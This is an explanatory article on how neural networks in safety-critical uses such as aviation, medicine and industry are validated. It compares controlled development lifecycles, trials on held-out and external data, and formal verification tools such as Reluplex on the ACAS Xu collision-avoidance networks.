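# Validating learned systems: formal development methods and proof versus trials on outside data

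## What it means to validate a learned system

Validating a learned system means gathering evidence that it does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. A learned system's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote as in an ordinary program. The main example is the neural network, an adjustable formula that turns input numbers, such as sensor readings, into output numbers, such as the probability of a fault. Nobody writes down in advance what a network will do for every input, so an assessor cannot approve it by reading its instructions.

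Formal methods and trials provide two kinds of evidence for validating a learned system. Formal methods are either a controlled development process or a mathematical proof about the finished network. Trials run the finished network on cases that weren't used to build it and count its failures. Engineers, regulators and doctors have disagreed since the 1990s about which gives better assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system will do what its users need.

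### How a network gets its behaviour

Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, used a marine engine to explain how neural networks differ from ordinary software. An engineer building a conventional model works out the engine's physical processes, writes them as equations and programs a simulation, in principle without ever running an engine. To build a neural network model, the engineer records a real engine at work and adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs match the recordings. The software that makes the adjustments is the same for every application. Everything specific to the engine is in the adjusted numbers, which are much harder to interpret than source code.

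The formula is built from nodes. A node multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and passes the sum through an activation function. Its output feeds the nodes of the next layer. *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (Dybowski and Gant, 2001) traces the original version to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. That node gave 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, and someone had to set the weights by hand. Today an algorithm finds the weights, in a process called training.

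A network learns from training data, a set of examples that each pair an input with the right answer. An error function measures the total gap between the right answers and the network's outputs. The algorithm changes the weights step by step to shrink that error, until further steps no longer help. It may not find the best weights, because it can settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though better weights exist further away. Nabney, Paven and colleagues, in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, therefore advised training the network several times from different random starting points.

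A small error on the training data is weak evidence of anything. Paven illustrated this with a flexible model that passes exactly through every training point. Its training error is zero, but the points contain measurement noise, the model has reproduced the noise as well, and between the points it sometimes swings wildly. A simpler model that misses many of the points slightly does much better on fresh ones. Statisticians call the flexible model's fault overfitting, and they call good performance on cases outside the training data generalisation. To measure it, developers keep back some examples, the test data, until training is over. (Many also keep back a "validation set" for choosing between candidate networks. Despite the name, that set is a development tool and has little to do with validation as a safety engineer uses the word.)

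Networks usually generalise well to inputs that lie among their training examples and badly to inputs far from them, but "among" is hard to define. With one input variable and two training examples far apart, a network may give a better answer just beyond one of the examples than midway between them. Paven therefore proposed trusting a network's answers more where training examples are dense and less where they are sparse, with no sharp line between the regions.

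### Specification, verification and validation

A learned system's specification states exactly what the system must and must not do. For a network that filters alarms in an intensive care unit, the specification might require that it never silence an alarm while the patient's blood oxygen is below a stated level. Verification means checking that the network meets its specification. Validation is the wider check that the network gives nurses what they need on a working ward. A network can pass verification and fail validation if the specification sets the wrong oxygen level or doesn't account for premature babies.

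The ward also determines the operating conditions, which are the situations the filter runs in and how often each occurs. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or case under stated operating conditions. The rate means very little without those conditions, since the same filter might fail once a month among adults and once a day among newborns.

These terms are hard to apply to neural networks. Developers mostly use networks for problems where nobody can write down an efficient solution, and they cannot predict a network's accuracy before training it. Nabney and colleagues concluded that a precise functional specification is not possible when development starts. An assessor may therefore have only a partial specification to verify the network against, and much of the assessment then depends on validation.

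### Why non-linearity matters

If networks were linear, an assessor could determine exactly what they compute with relatively few tests. A linear model with d inputs computes w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, so it has d + 1 unknown weights. Setting every input to zero gives w₀. Setting the first input to 1 and the rest to zero gives w₀ + w₁, and subtracting w₀ gives w₁. Repeating this for each of the other inputs gives the remaining weights. A model with a hundred inputs therefore needs 101 tests, after which the assessor can calculate its output for any input, though the model may still describe the engine badly.

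Networks escape this argument through their activation functions, which, as Paven noted, are their only non-linear components. A common choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph runs flat, bends once and then climbs. Three such bends are enough to defeat a sensible-looking test plan. Suppose that a network should return its single input unchanged, for any x from 0 to 1, and that training has instead produced

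f(x) = x + 100[ReLU(x − 0.50) − 2ReLU(x − 0.51) + ReLU(x − 0.52)].

The graph of f is a straight line with one narrow spike between x = 0.50 and x = 0.52. Up to x = 0.50 all three ReLU terms are zero and f(x) = x, which is correct. Between 0.50 and 0.51 only the ReLU(x − 0.50) term is active, so the error rises with a slope of 100. At x = 0.51 it reaches 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the network returns 1.51. After that the middle term falls twice as steeply as the first term rises, so by x = 0.52 the error is back to 100 × (0.02 − 2 × 0.01) = 0. From there on the three terms cancel. At x = 0.6, for instance, they sum to 0.10 − 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.

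An assessor who tests the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 finds all eleven outputs exactly right. If the model were known to be linear, any two of these results would show that it is correct on every input. Without that knowledge, the model could still have an error as large as the whole input range somewhere between the tested points. A finer grid would not rule this out, because a narrower spike in the error could fit between its points too.

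Random trials do better, but their results depend on how x is distributed in operation. If an error of 0.5 or more counts as a failure, the network fails from x = 0.505 to x = 0.515, one hundredth of the range. If the operating conditions spread x evenly between 0 and 1, the failure rate is one in a hundred, and a trial of 1,000 random cases should show about ten failures. If the equipment always operates close to x = 0.51, the same network fails in nearly every case.

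Someone who can read the network's weights can also prove how large its error gets. The error follows a straight line between one bend and the next, so its largest value must lie at a bend or at an end of the range. Checking five inputs (0, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 1) therefore establishes the worst error over infinitely many inputs. The proof is short because this network has three bends and one input. In larger networks, the number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Yet aviation needs conclusions that cover every input. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002) wrote in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* that before a non-linear model can serve in a safety-critical role on a civil aircraft, testing must verify that no combination of inputs produces an undesirable output.

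### Held-out data and external data

The spike also shows why it matters where test data come from. Suppose x is an engine's load as a fraction of its maximum, and the ship that supplied the recordings never ran at around half load. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the recordings as test data, they will find no failure however many recordings they have, because the test data contain the same gap as the training data. Such held-out data are new to the network but come from the same source as the training data. External data come from different places, times, people or equipment than the development data. Recordings from the first voyage of a second ship that cruises at half load could expose the fault.

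Mathematical guarantees of generalisation have the same restriction. Paven described a result for networks that sort inputs into two classes. For a tolerable error rate ε below one quarter, ε and the network's structure determine a required number of randomly drawn training examples. If the network gets at most a fraction ε/2 of that many examples wrong, then with probability close to 1 its error rate on future cases is at most ε. The required number is often too large to be practical. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, with the same situations in the same proportions. A difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift, and under a shift the guarantee no longer holds. Paven advised anyone copying a network to a new site to check that the new environment matches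 the old one and, if in doubt, to retrain and retest.

### Two meanings of "formal"

People in this debate use the word "formal" in two different senses, which causes confusion. Sometimes they mean a formalised process, such as a lifecycle method, which is a prescribed sequence of development steps, each with records and checks that an assessor can inspect. The hazard studies of the process industries are also formal in this sense. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for example, a team works through a design with a fixed list of guide words and asks at each point what could go wrong.

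At other times "formal" means mathematical. A proof shows that a trained model has a stated property for every input in a stated set, as the five checks did for the spike. ISO (2023), the international standards body, uses "formal methods" this way in ISO/IEC 24029-2, its standard on neural networks. One property the standard covers is reachability, roughly, which outputs a permitted set of inputs can produce.

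Signed records and proofs cannot replace each other. A complete set of signed records would not have revealed the error at x = 0.51, and an assessor cannot judge the quality of the engine recordings from a proof about the network's output.

Early writers doubted that proof had much to offer. Paven thought a formal proof of a network application's correctness "in general impossible", as for conventional software, and Nabney and colleagues softened this to "impractical". Both were judging proofs of full correctness. Paven's objection was one of principle, because developers know the true function only through samples of data and so have no exact function to prove the network equal to. That objection does not apply to a limited property, such as "the output never exceeds 1.2".

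### How the dispute arose

In the mid-1980s several researchers independently found back-propagation, a practical way to train networks with more than one layer of weights, and over the following decade hospitals and industry began using them. Tech Monitor's report from an Oxford meeting of the Neural Computing Applications Forum described two systems then on trial, one to cut false alarms in intensive care units and the other to monitor machinery at Blyth Power Station in north-east England. Chapters in Dybowski and Gant's collection cover cervical smears, sleep disorders and the care of newborns.

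Enthusiasm for neural networks exceeded the evidence for them. Dybowski and Gant quote a 1995 warning about this from Jeremy Wyatt, a specialist in medical computing. StatLog, a large European project, had compared five neural and 19 other methods on 22 data sets, and a neural method was the most accurate on only one. Traditional statistical methods were the most accurate on 15, including all three medical sets. The StatLog researchers judged networks more favorably, concluding that they were best or near best in almost every case when used with care. Both assessments were based on measured accuracy.

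Assessors of safety-critical software had a different worry, because their criteria, as Paven explained, dealt mainly with whether developers had used appropriate methods. Those methods required an algorithm and a rigorous specification of it, and a network had neither. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and also assesses software, worked with Aston University to determine what an assessor should check instead.

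One position among assessors is to trust systems that were built and checked according to set rules. They reason that tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, so confidence has to come from knowing how the system was made or what its structure allows. Kurd and Kelly held a version of this view in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. They objected that good test scores left the network a black box whose hazards nobody could identify by analysis, and they wanted arguments based on the network itself more than records of the steps its developers had followed.

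The rival position, that we should trust what has worked on real cases, came from medicine. *Prognostic models* (Wyatt and Altman, 1995) sets out what doctors should demand of any formula that predicts how patients will fare. Its developers should check its error rates on a large set of cases that they did not use to derive it. Someone should then test it separately, at another time and place, which Wyatt and Altman found was surprisingly rare. Finally, a controlled trial should measure whether giving doctors the predictions changes what they do or how patients fare. Wyatt and Altman supported this last requirement by comparing the formulas to drugs, which nobody prescribes routinely on laboratory tests alone.

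In practice, few people held either position in its pure form. Wyatt and Altman also wanted a model's structure to be apparent to the doctors relying on it, and considered neural networks less suitable for clinical use for that reason. Nabney and colleagues held that neither checking the development process nor testing the finished product was sufficient alone. The harder disagreement is over networks with strong evidence of only one kind, such as one that has excellent results on real patients but that nobody can explain, or one that has immaculate development records but only limited trials.

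In 2001 Paulo Lisboa reviewed the field for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, in *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. Kurd and Kelly, who cite it as an extensive review of many areas of use, observed that networks had stayed in advisory roles because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for giving them larger ones. HSE specialists are still working on a method for assessing industrial AI. In slides from December 2025, which do not necessarily reflect HSE policy, Chambers (2025) proposed adapting HAZOP and three other established risk-analysis techniques, and described the result as a possible initial step towards a practical framework.

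## What a controlled development process can show

By 1997 Lloyd's Register and Aston University had a working method for assessing neural networks. Nabney and colleagues wrote guidelines for assessors who knew ordinary software, then tried them on two real projects with help from Lloyd's Register's software assessors. Under the guidelines, developers follow a development lifecycle and keep records at each step, and an assessor inspects the records and test results. Aviation regulators are now working on a much longer version of this approach.

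### The Aston and Lloyd's Register study

The lifecycle has six phases. Developers first define the problem and how they will measure success. They then collect data and find out how serious each kind of error would be and what people already know about the system, such as how smoothly its output should vary. Next they look for missing or corrupt values and decide how to prepare the data. They then train several models, including simple ones as benchmarks. After that, they integrate the chosen model with the surrounding software. Once it is in operation, they keep checking it and retrain it when necessary. Developers often have to return to an earlier phase, and collecting and preparing data can take up to 40% of their time.

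Nabney and colleagues compared training to compiling, which turns a programmer's source code into machine code. The training software corresponds to the compiler, and is small and general enough to assess by ordinary means. The finished weights correspond to the machine code and the data to the source code, so developers have to keep the data under the same control as any other project document. They also have to record the random numbers they used to start the training and split the data, or nobody can repeat the result.

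Under the guidelines, an assessor checks both how the developers worked and how the network performed in its tests. The first project shows why one check would not have been enough.

Questar, a product of Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, reads an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) and scores once a second how awake a sleeper is. It scores a night in ten seconds, while an expert scoring by hand in 30-second steps needs about an hour. Its developers compared it with hand scoring on 7,200 samples and tried it under clinical conditions, and its scores agreed with an expert's as well as a second expert's did. The number of samples is hard to interpret because Nabney and colleagues do not give the number of sleepers. The samples would cover two hours of sleep at one a second, or 60 hours at one per 30-second step. Nabney and colleagues still called the testing "commendably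 thorough", and clinicians were already using Questar as a diagnostic aid.

The assessors found several gaps that the good results had not revealed. The developers had set the performance targets only at the end of the project, when they could hardly miss them. The developers' error bars, meant to show how far to trust each score, were unreliable on new data. The product did not check for unfamiliar inputs and tended to score them as "wakefulness", so an unusual recording could have looked like a bad night's sleep. Nobody had studied how a different type of EEG recorder would affect the scores, or asked clinicians how much harm each kind of wrong score would cause.

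In the other project, which was at an early stage, Aston and a manufacturer of engine management systems wanted a network to replace the look-up tables that set a car engine's ignition timing and fuel injection. The assessors found that the objectives had not been ranked and that early findings were scattered through notebooks. The developers had also assumed, without checking, that the measurement noise was equally large everywhere. If the noise is larger at high load, training gives the least reliable measurements too much influence.

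Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors could validate a well-developed and properly tested network "with an effectiveness comparable to conventional software". They based this judgement on assessments of two systems, one of which was their own university's project, and did not track how often either system failed. They also admitted that for some guidelines an assessor could check only whether the developers had followed rules of thumb, which they thought undesirable where the integrity requirements are highest. Fischer (1997), in a follow-up thesis for the same project, concentrated on the weakest area, how to tell whether a data set is good enough.

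### Later lifecycles

NASA's guide, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), adapted a general software standard to a flight control system meant to keep an aircraft flyable after a failure such as a stuck rudder. Some of its steps concern people and paperwork, such as the requirement that the team include neural network experts and engineers who have tested safety-critical systems. Many others test the network itself. Developers train it on increasingly complex data until it reaches its lowest error with the fewest weights, then freeze the weights and report the smallest, largest and average error on test data. They also look for gaps in the wind tunnel data and check the outputs between data points for unexpected jumps, to find faults like the spike at x = 0.51. The guide concentrates on networks that stop learning before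 flight and leaves most of the problem of networks that learn in the air to further research.

In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, who had objected to treating networks as black boxes, proposed a safety lifecycle for a kind of network that represents knowledge as symbolic rules. Engineers put in initial rules, train the network to refine them, then extract the revised rules and search them for hazards, much as they would with a conventional design. An assessor can then analyse the rules as well as the development records and test scores. The method requires a network whose behaviour can be expressed in readable rules, which is hard to achieve when the input is camera images.

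### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version "learning assurance". Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, generalise, and withstand disturbances.

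Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests that check the code against the requirements. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint project between EASA and the company Daedalean, lists the steps along the W. One of EASA's use cases is a camera system that guides a landing. For a network that finds the runway in such a system, the steps would be roughly as follows.

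The applicant starts with requirements, particularly the operational design domain (the ranges of conditions in which the network has to work). For a runway camera, these might include height, distance, weather, brightness and blur from vibration. Experts review the ranges. The applicant also sets requirements for the data, such as where each image comes from, how accurate its label is, and how independent the test data must be from the rest.

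Then people collect the images, label them, clean them and divide them into training, validation and test sets. They have to show that the images cover the domain. One method EASA suggests is to cut the range of each condition into bands, which divides the domain into boxes, and to count the images in each box. Six conditions with ten bands each produce a million boxes. EASA concedes that judging completeness takes extensive expert work in most cases, and that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

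Before training, the applicant records the type of model, the error function and the performance it expects, and confirms that the network will not go on learning in service. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a guarantee of the kind Paven described. One formula in the concept paper limits the gap between the error rates in training and in operation, with probability 1 − δ:

gap < √( [d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)] / N )

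Here N is the number of training examples, and d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the type of model is. If d is one million, which is modest for a network that processes images, ten million training images give a bound of about 0.55, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong more than half the time. A billion images reduce the bound to about 0.09. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests that for now applicants derive one from a large test set instead. With 10,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. Developers can therefore meet this objective in practice by running a trial.

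Next the developers train the network, keep the training curves, and use the validation set to choose between candidates. They also document any later steps to shrink the network, such as deleting weights.

The developers then verify the learning on the test set. They measure performance, check each requirement, disturb the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs stay stable, and try adverse conditions such as snow and fog. If poor results lead them to go back and change something, the test set may no longer count as independent, and they may need a new one. EASA wants evidence of stability across the whole domain. As *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out, no finite test set can certify that, which is one reason researchers turned to tools that prove properties of networks.

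The last steps move the network from the computers that trained it to the much smaller ones on the aircraft. Differences in software and arithmetic can change its outputs, so engineers must show that the installed version still computes what the trained one did. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of this equivalence for certification. The engineers rerun the test set on the installed version, integrate it into the whole system, and check that system against its original requirements.

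### Where the rules stood in 2026

None of this was binding in European aviation by September 2026, when EASA (2026) described two documents, both still proposals, to a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. One, published on 10 November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A further proposal was due in 2026 to add these general rules to the regulations for particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The other document is a new issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and to operations with no human present.

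The matching industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to recognise it as a way to comply with the rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, gave mid-2026 as the planned date for its first release, but in August 2026 *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* still cited the 2025 consultation draft. The draft covers only levels C and D of aviation's criticality scale, on which A is the highest. The working group has not agreed on guidance for A or B, and EASA has said that it will not initially accept learned components at those levels.

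Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a document on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less consensus than a full international standard.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation is at an earlier stage. It commissioned Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which sets out problems and research needs but no rules for applicants. British nuclear sites justify a computer-based system in two parts. They show that its makers followed accepted good practice throughout ("production excellence"), and they have independent people test and analyse it. Adelard expects learned systems to go through both parts and sees problems with each.

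The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual products. The first case it agreed on was a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 focuses on how developers work and puts too little emphasis on evaluating what they deploy. The FAA wants applicants to give evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

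### The argument for relying on process

The FAA's concern is about an argument that most lifecycle standards leave unstated. The argument is that dangerous failures come from errors people make during development, and that reviews, records and tests at each step catch those errors so that developers can correct them. A system that has passed enough of these controls would therefore be safe to use. This holds only if the errors that slip through are few enough, or harmless enough, to keep the failure rate acceptable for the intended use.

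In ordinary software it's reasonable to trace failures to development errors, because people wrote every instruction and requirement, and a wrong output normally results from somebody's mistake. Networks can fail without any such mistake. The engine network with the spike could have come from accurate recordings, correct training code and a sensible choice of model. It spiked because the training data included nothing near half load to hold the output down. Adelard calls the notion of a fault in a learned component "contestable" because no engineer designed the behaviour.

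It is sometimes fair to call a missing recording, such as the engine at half load, an error, and a reviewer who compared the recordings with the ship's likely use might have noticed the gap. But with a million boxes to fill there will always be gaps, and most do no harm. If "error" covers any gap that later turns out to matter, the claim that failures come from errors becomes true by definition, and reviewers no longer know what to look for.

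Many failures have ordinary causes. People mislabel images, mix up units, or develop a network with one camera and install it with another. Controls can catch mistakes like these, and the Questar assessment is decent evidence that they do, since it found problems that tests on thousands of samples had missed.

Some of the controls that work best on ordinary software are less effective on learned systems. Programmers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can score 100% on a neural network, because every input exercises all the nodes to some degree. Errors are also harder to correct. A programmer can usually change one line and leave the rest alone, but retraining a network to correct one output may alter its outputs everywhere. Adelard concludes that each change requires repeating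 all the tests and may well introduce new errors. It adds that even if the industry agreed on good practice, compliance might show little about most learned models, because good practice aims to prevent and remove faults.

Nobody has measured how the failure rate of learned systems depends on the process used to develop them. That would require counting in-service failures across many networks built under stricter and looser control. Aviation can't provide that data yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in 2025, expected EASA's first formal approvals only at the end of that year. The link is weak even for ordinary software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, warns that developing a program to a given level does not establish its failure rate. Aviation's confidence in DO-178C rests partly on decades of flying with software built that way, a kind of trial that learned systems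 haven't had.

### Two networks with the same records

Suppose a team trains the engine network twice with the same recordings, code, plan and reviewers, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. One network returns its input correctly everywhere and the other has the spike, but both get the same test score because the ship's recordings cannot reveal the spike. The two sets of records differ only in the seed, which doesn't help an assessor identify the faulty network. An assessor who relies on the records therefore has to approve both networks or neither, even though one of them is dangerous on any ship that cruises at half load.

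EASA's process includes a partial defence, which is that applicants are asked to analyse how much the result of training depends on chance factors such as the random initial weights. A team that trained ten networks and compared their outputs at half load would see them disagree, even without recordings at that load to show which was right. But the team would have to think to check half load, and ten networks can agree on a wrong answer.

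A better defence is the weaker claim that a good process may make dangerous networks rarer, as a good factory produces fewer bad parts, without guaranteeing that any particular network is safe. This is plausible, but it is a claim about a failure rate, so somebody would need to count the failures to support it.

### What trials owe to the process

Supporters of lifecycle methods can also point out that a trial result is believable only if the test cases were new to the network, which an assessor can't tell from the score. Data leakage occurs when information that the network should not have, usually about the test cases, gets into its development. If that information reveals the answers, the network will score well, and running it again on the same test data will only repeat the good score.

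Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, surveyed the problem in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They collected reviews by researchers who had found leakage in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers, some of which drew far too optimistic conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted the causes into eight types. Some studies had no separate test set, or had the same case in both the training and test data. Other studies used models with an input that revealed the answer, or models trained on data from after the events they were supposed to predict.

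They also reanalyzed studies that predict civil wars, where complex models seemed to do far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper they checked that claimed this advantage suffered from leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

The survey did not count how many sound papers the same fields had produced, so the 294 papers do not give a rate of leakage. They were also research papers, and their models were not developed under anything like learning assurance. The survey therefore shows that leakage is widespread and easy to miss, but it does not show that a controlled development lifecycle prevents it.

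A controlled development process may well miss overlap between training and test data. For safety-related uses, EASA says that the test set should share no data points with the training or validation sets. Suppose a camera films a landing at 30 frames a second and the developers set aside a random fifth of the frames for testing. The split meets the requirement because no frame is in both sets, but about 96% of the test frames have an almost identical frame in the training data, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. To avoid this, the developers would have to set aside whole landings, and preferably whole airports. Similarly, the value of Questar's 7,200 samples depends on whether the sleepers in the test were new to the network.

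The order of the steps also matters. EASA lists filling in missing values, generally with the mean of the data set, as a preparation step, and splits the data into three sets only at the end. Developers who follow that order literally will compute the mean partly from future test cases. The effect of one mean is usually small, but preparing training and test data together is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types of leakage, and it can seriously distort the test results when many values are missing.

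Whatever assessors think of the rest of the lifecycle, leakage gives them a strong reason to inspect how developers handled their data, especially held-out data, which the developers have had all along. If somebody else collects new cases after the developers freeze the weights, that rules out most forms of leakage. Assessors still need records to confirm when the weights were frozen and that nobody excluded awkward cases.

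## What can be proved about a trained network

A proof uses no test cases, so leaked ones can't invalidate it. A program called a verifier takes the finished weights and checks whether any permitted input could produce a forbidden output. The result covers inputs that nobody thought to test, so it can provide the evidence of stability that EASA wants.

Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. For the engine network with the spike, X could be every load from 0 to 1, and Y every output up to 1.2. The load x = 0.51 is a counterexample to that property, because the network returns 1.51 there.

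### A proof worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which uses the lowest and highest possible values in each layer to bound the values in the next. Since a and b lie between 0 and 1, a − b and b − a both lie between −1 and 1. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so each node's output lies between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the property.

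The bound is loose because interval arithmetic bounds each node separately, even though the two nodes share their inputs. It allows both nodes to output 1 at once, but the first node outputs 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and the second node then outputs 0.

Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack in the bound. If a is at least as large as b, then b − a is zero or negative, so the second node outputs 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first node outputs 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds with a margin.

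There is also a way to keep track of the shared inputs without splitting. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. Putting that line in place of each node gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and one line of algebra proves the property. Carrying straight-line bounds like these through many layers is called linear bound propagation.

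Straight-line bounds aren't always tight enough. If the second node is ReLU(a + b − 1) instead, its input still runs from −1 to 1, and the same method gives y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (a + b)/2 = a + 1/2, which can be as high as 1.5. The true maximum is 1. A verifier can find it by considering separately whether each node is active (has a positive input), which gives four cases. The output y is 2a − 1 if both nodes are active, a − b if only the first is, a + b − 1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. None of these exceeds 1.

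Most good verifiers combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and drop each piece once they have proved it. A method that only computes bounds is incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown", as interval arithmetic did here. A complete method keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Both kinds should be sound, meaning they never prove a false claim.

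### Why the worst case is hard

Each ReLU node can be active or inactive, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 nodes that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many for any computer to check. Verifiers avoid checking most of them because bounds often show that a node keeps the same state for every input in X, and fixing one node's state often determines the states of others.

No fast verification method is likely to work for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but a method that quickly found one whenever one existed would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

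Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "p or q or r". The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) equals 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if all are false. A network can compute this for each of n conditions and add up the results. The total can reach n only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition at once, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would quickly solve any such puzzle. (A few extra nodes keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

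Networks that come from training may be much easier than networks made from puzzles. Only experiments can show how much easier.

### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu gives unmanned aircraft turning advice to avoid other aircraft. In early development, the advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its size was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder) and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system selects the option with the lowest score. Each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation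 has its own network.

Earlier certification included tests on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient, because faults could lie between the simulated cases, and they built a complete verifier called Reluplex to search for them. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three of eight simple problems within four hours each, while Reluplex solved each of the eight in less than two minutes. Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the nodes, because the bounds then determined the rest.

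They then wrote ten properties, some of which they checked on many networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of these, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. Proving that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead took about five minutes per network. Another property, about distant and much slower intruders, took about 110 hours to check on 41 networks. The slowest proof about a single network took 50 hours.

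Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. The remaining counterexample was a real fault. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, one network could recommend something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict", contrary to the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, which was the only fault the study treated as needing correction, so the main gain from the proofs was the 130 guarantees.

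Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. At one test point, they found that moving each input value by up to 0.05 could change the advice, and proved that moving each by up to 0.025 could not.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. Researchers compare them every year at VNN-COMP, a competition whose organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others,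 settling about 94% of the problems. The 186 problems about ACAS Xu now have a limit of 116 seconds each.

The range of networks and properties is more informative than the 94% score, which doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an engineer's own network. The competing teams vote on which groups of problems enter the main track, and each group has to fit within a limit on total running time, but the people who propose problems often remove the easy ones.

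| What the network does | Parameters (weights and constants) | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a stated set of encounters |
| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The prediction stays in a stated range, or moves in the right direction when the readings change |
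| Classifies small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 does not change the answer |
| Sorts small photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Slight changes to the pixels do not change the answer |
| Classifies larger photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changing one pixel, several or all of them slightly does not change the answer |

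VGG16 is the largest network entered, but that doesn't mean verifiers routinely handle networks of that size. Difficulty depends less on size than on how many nodes can switch between active and inactive across the inputs in X. Changing one pixel of a photograph may switch very few nodes, even in an enormous network, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of speed and distance.

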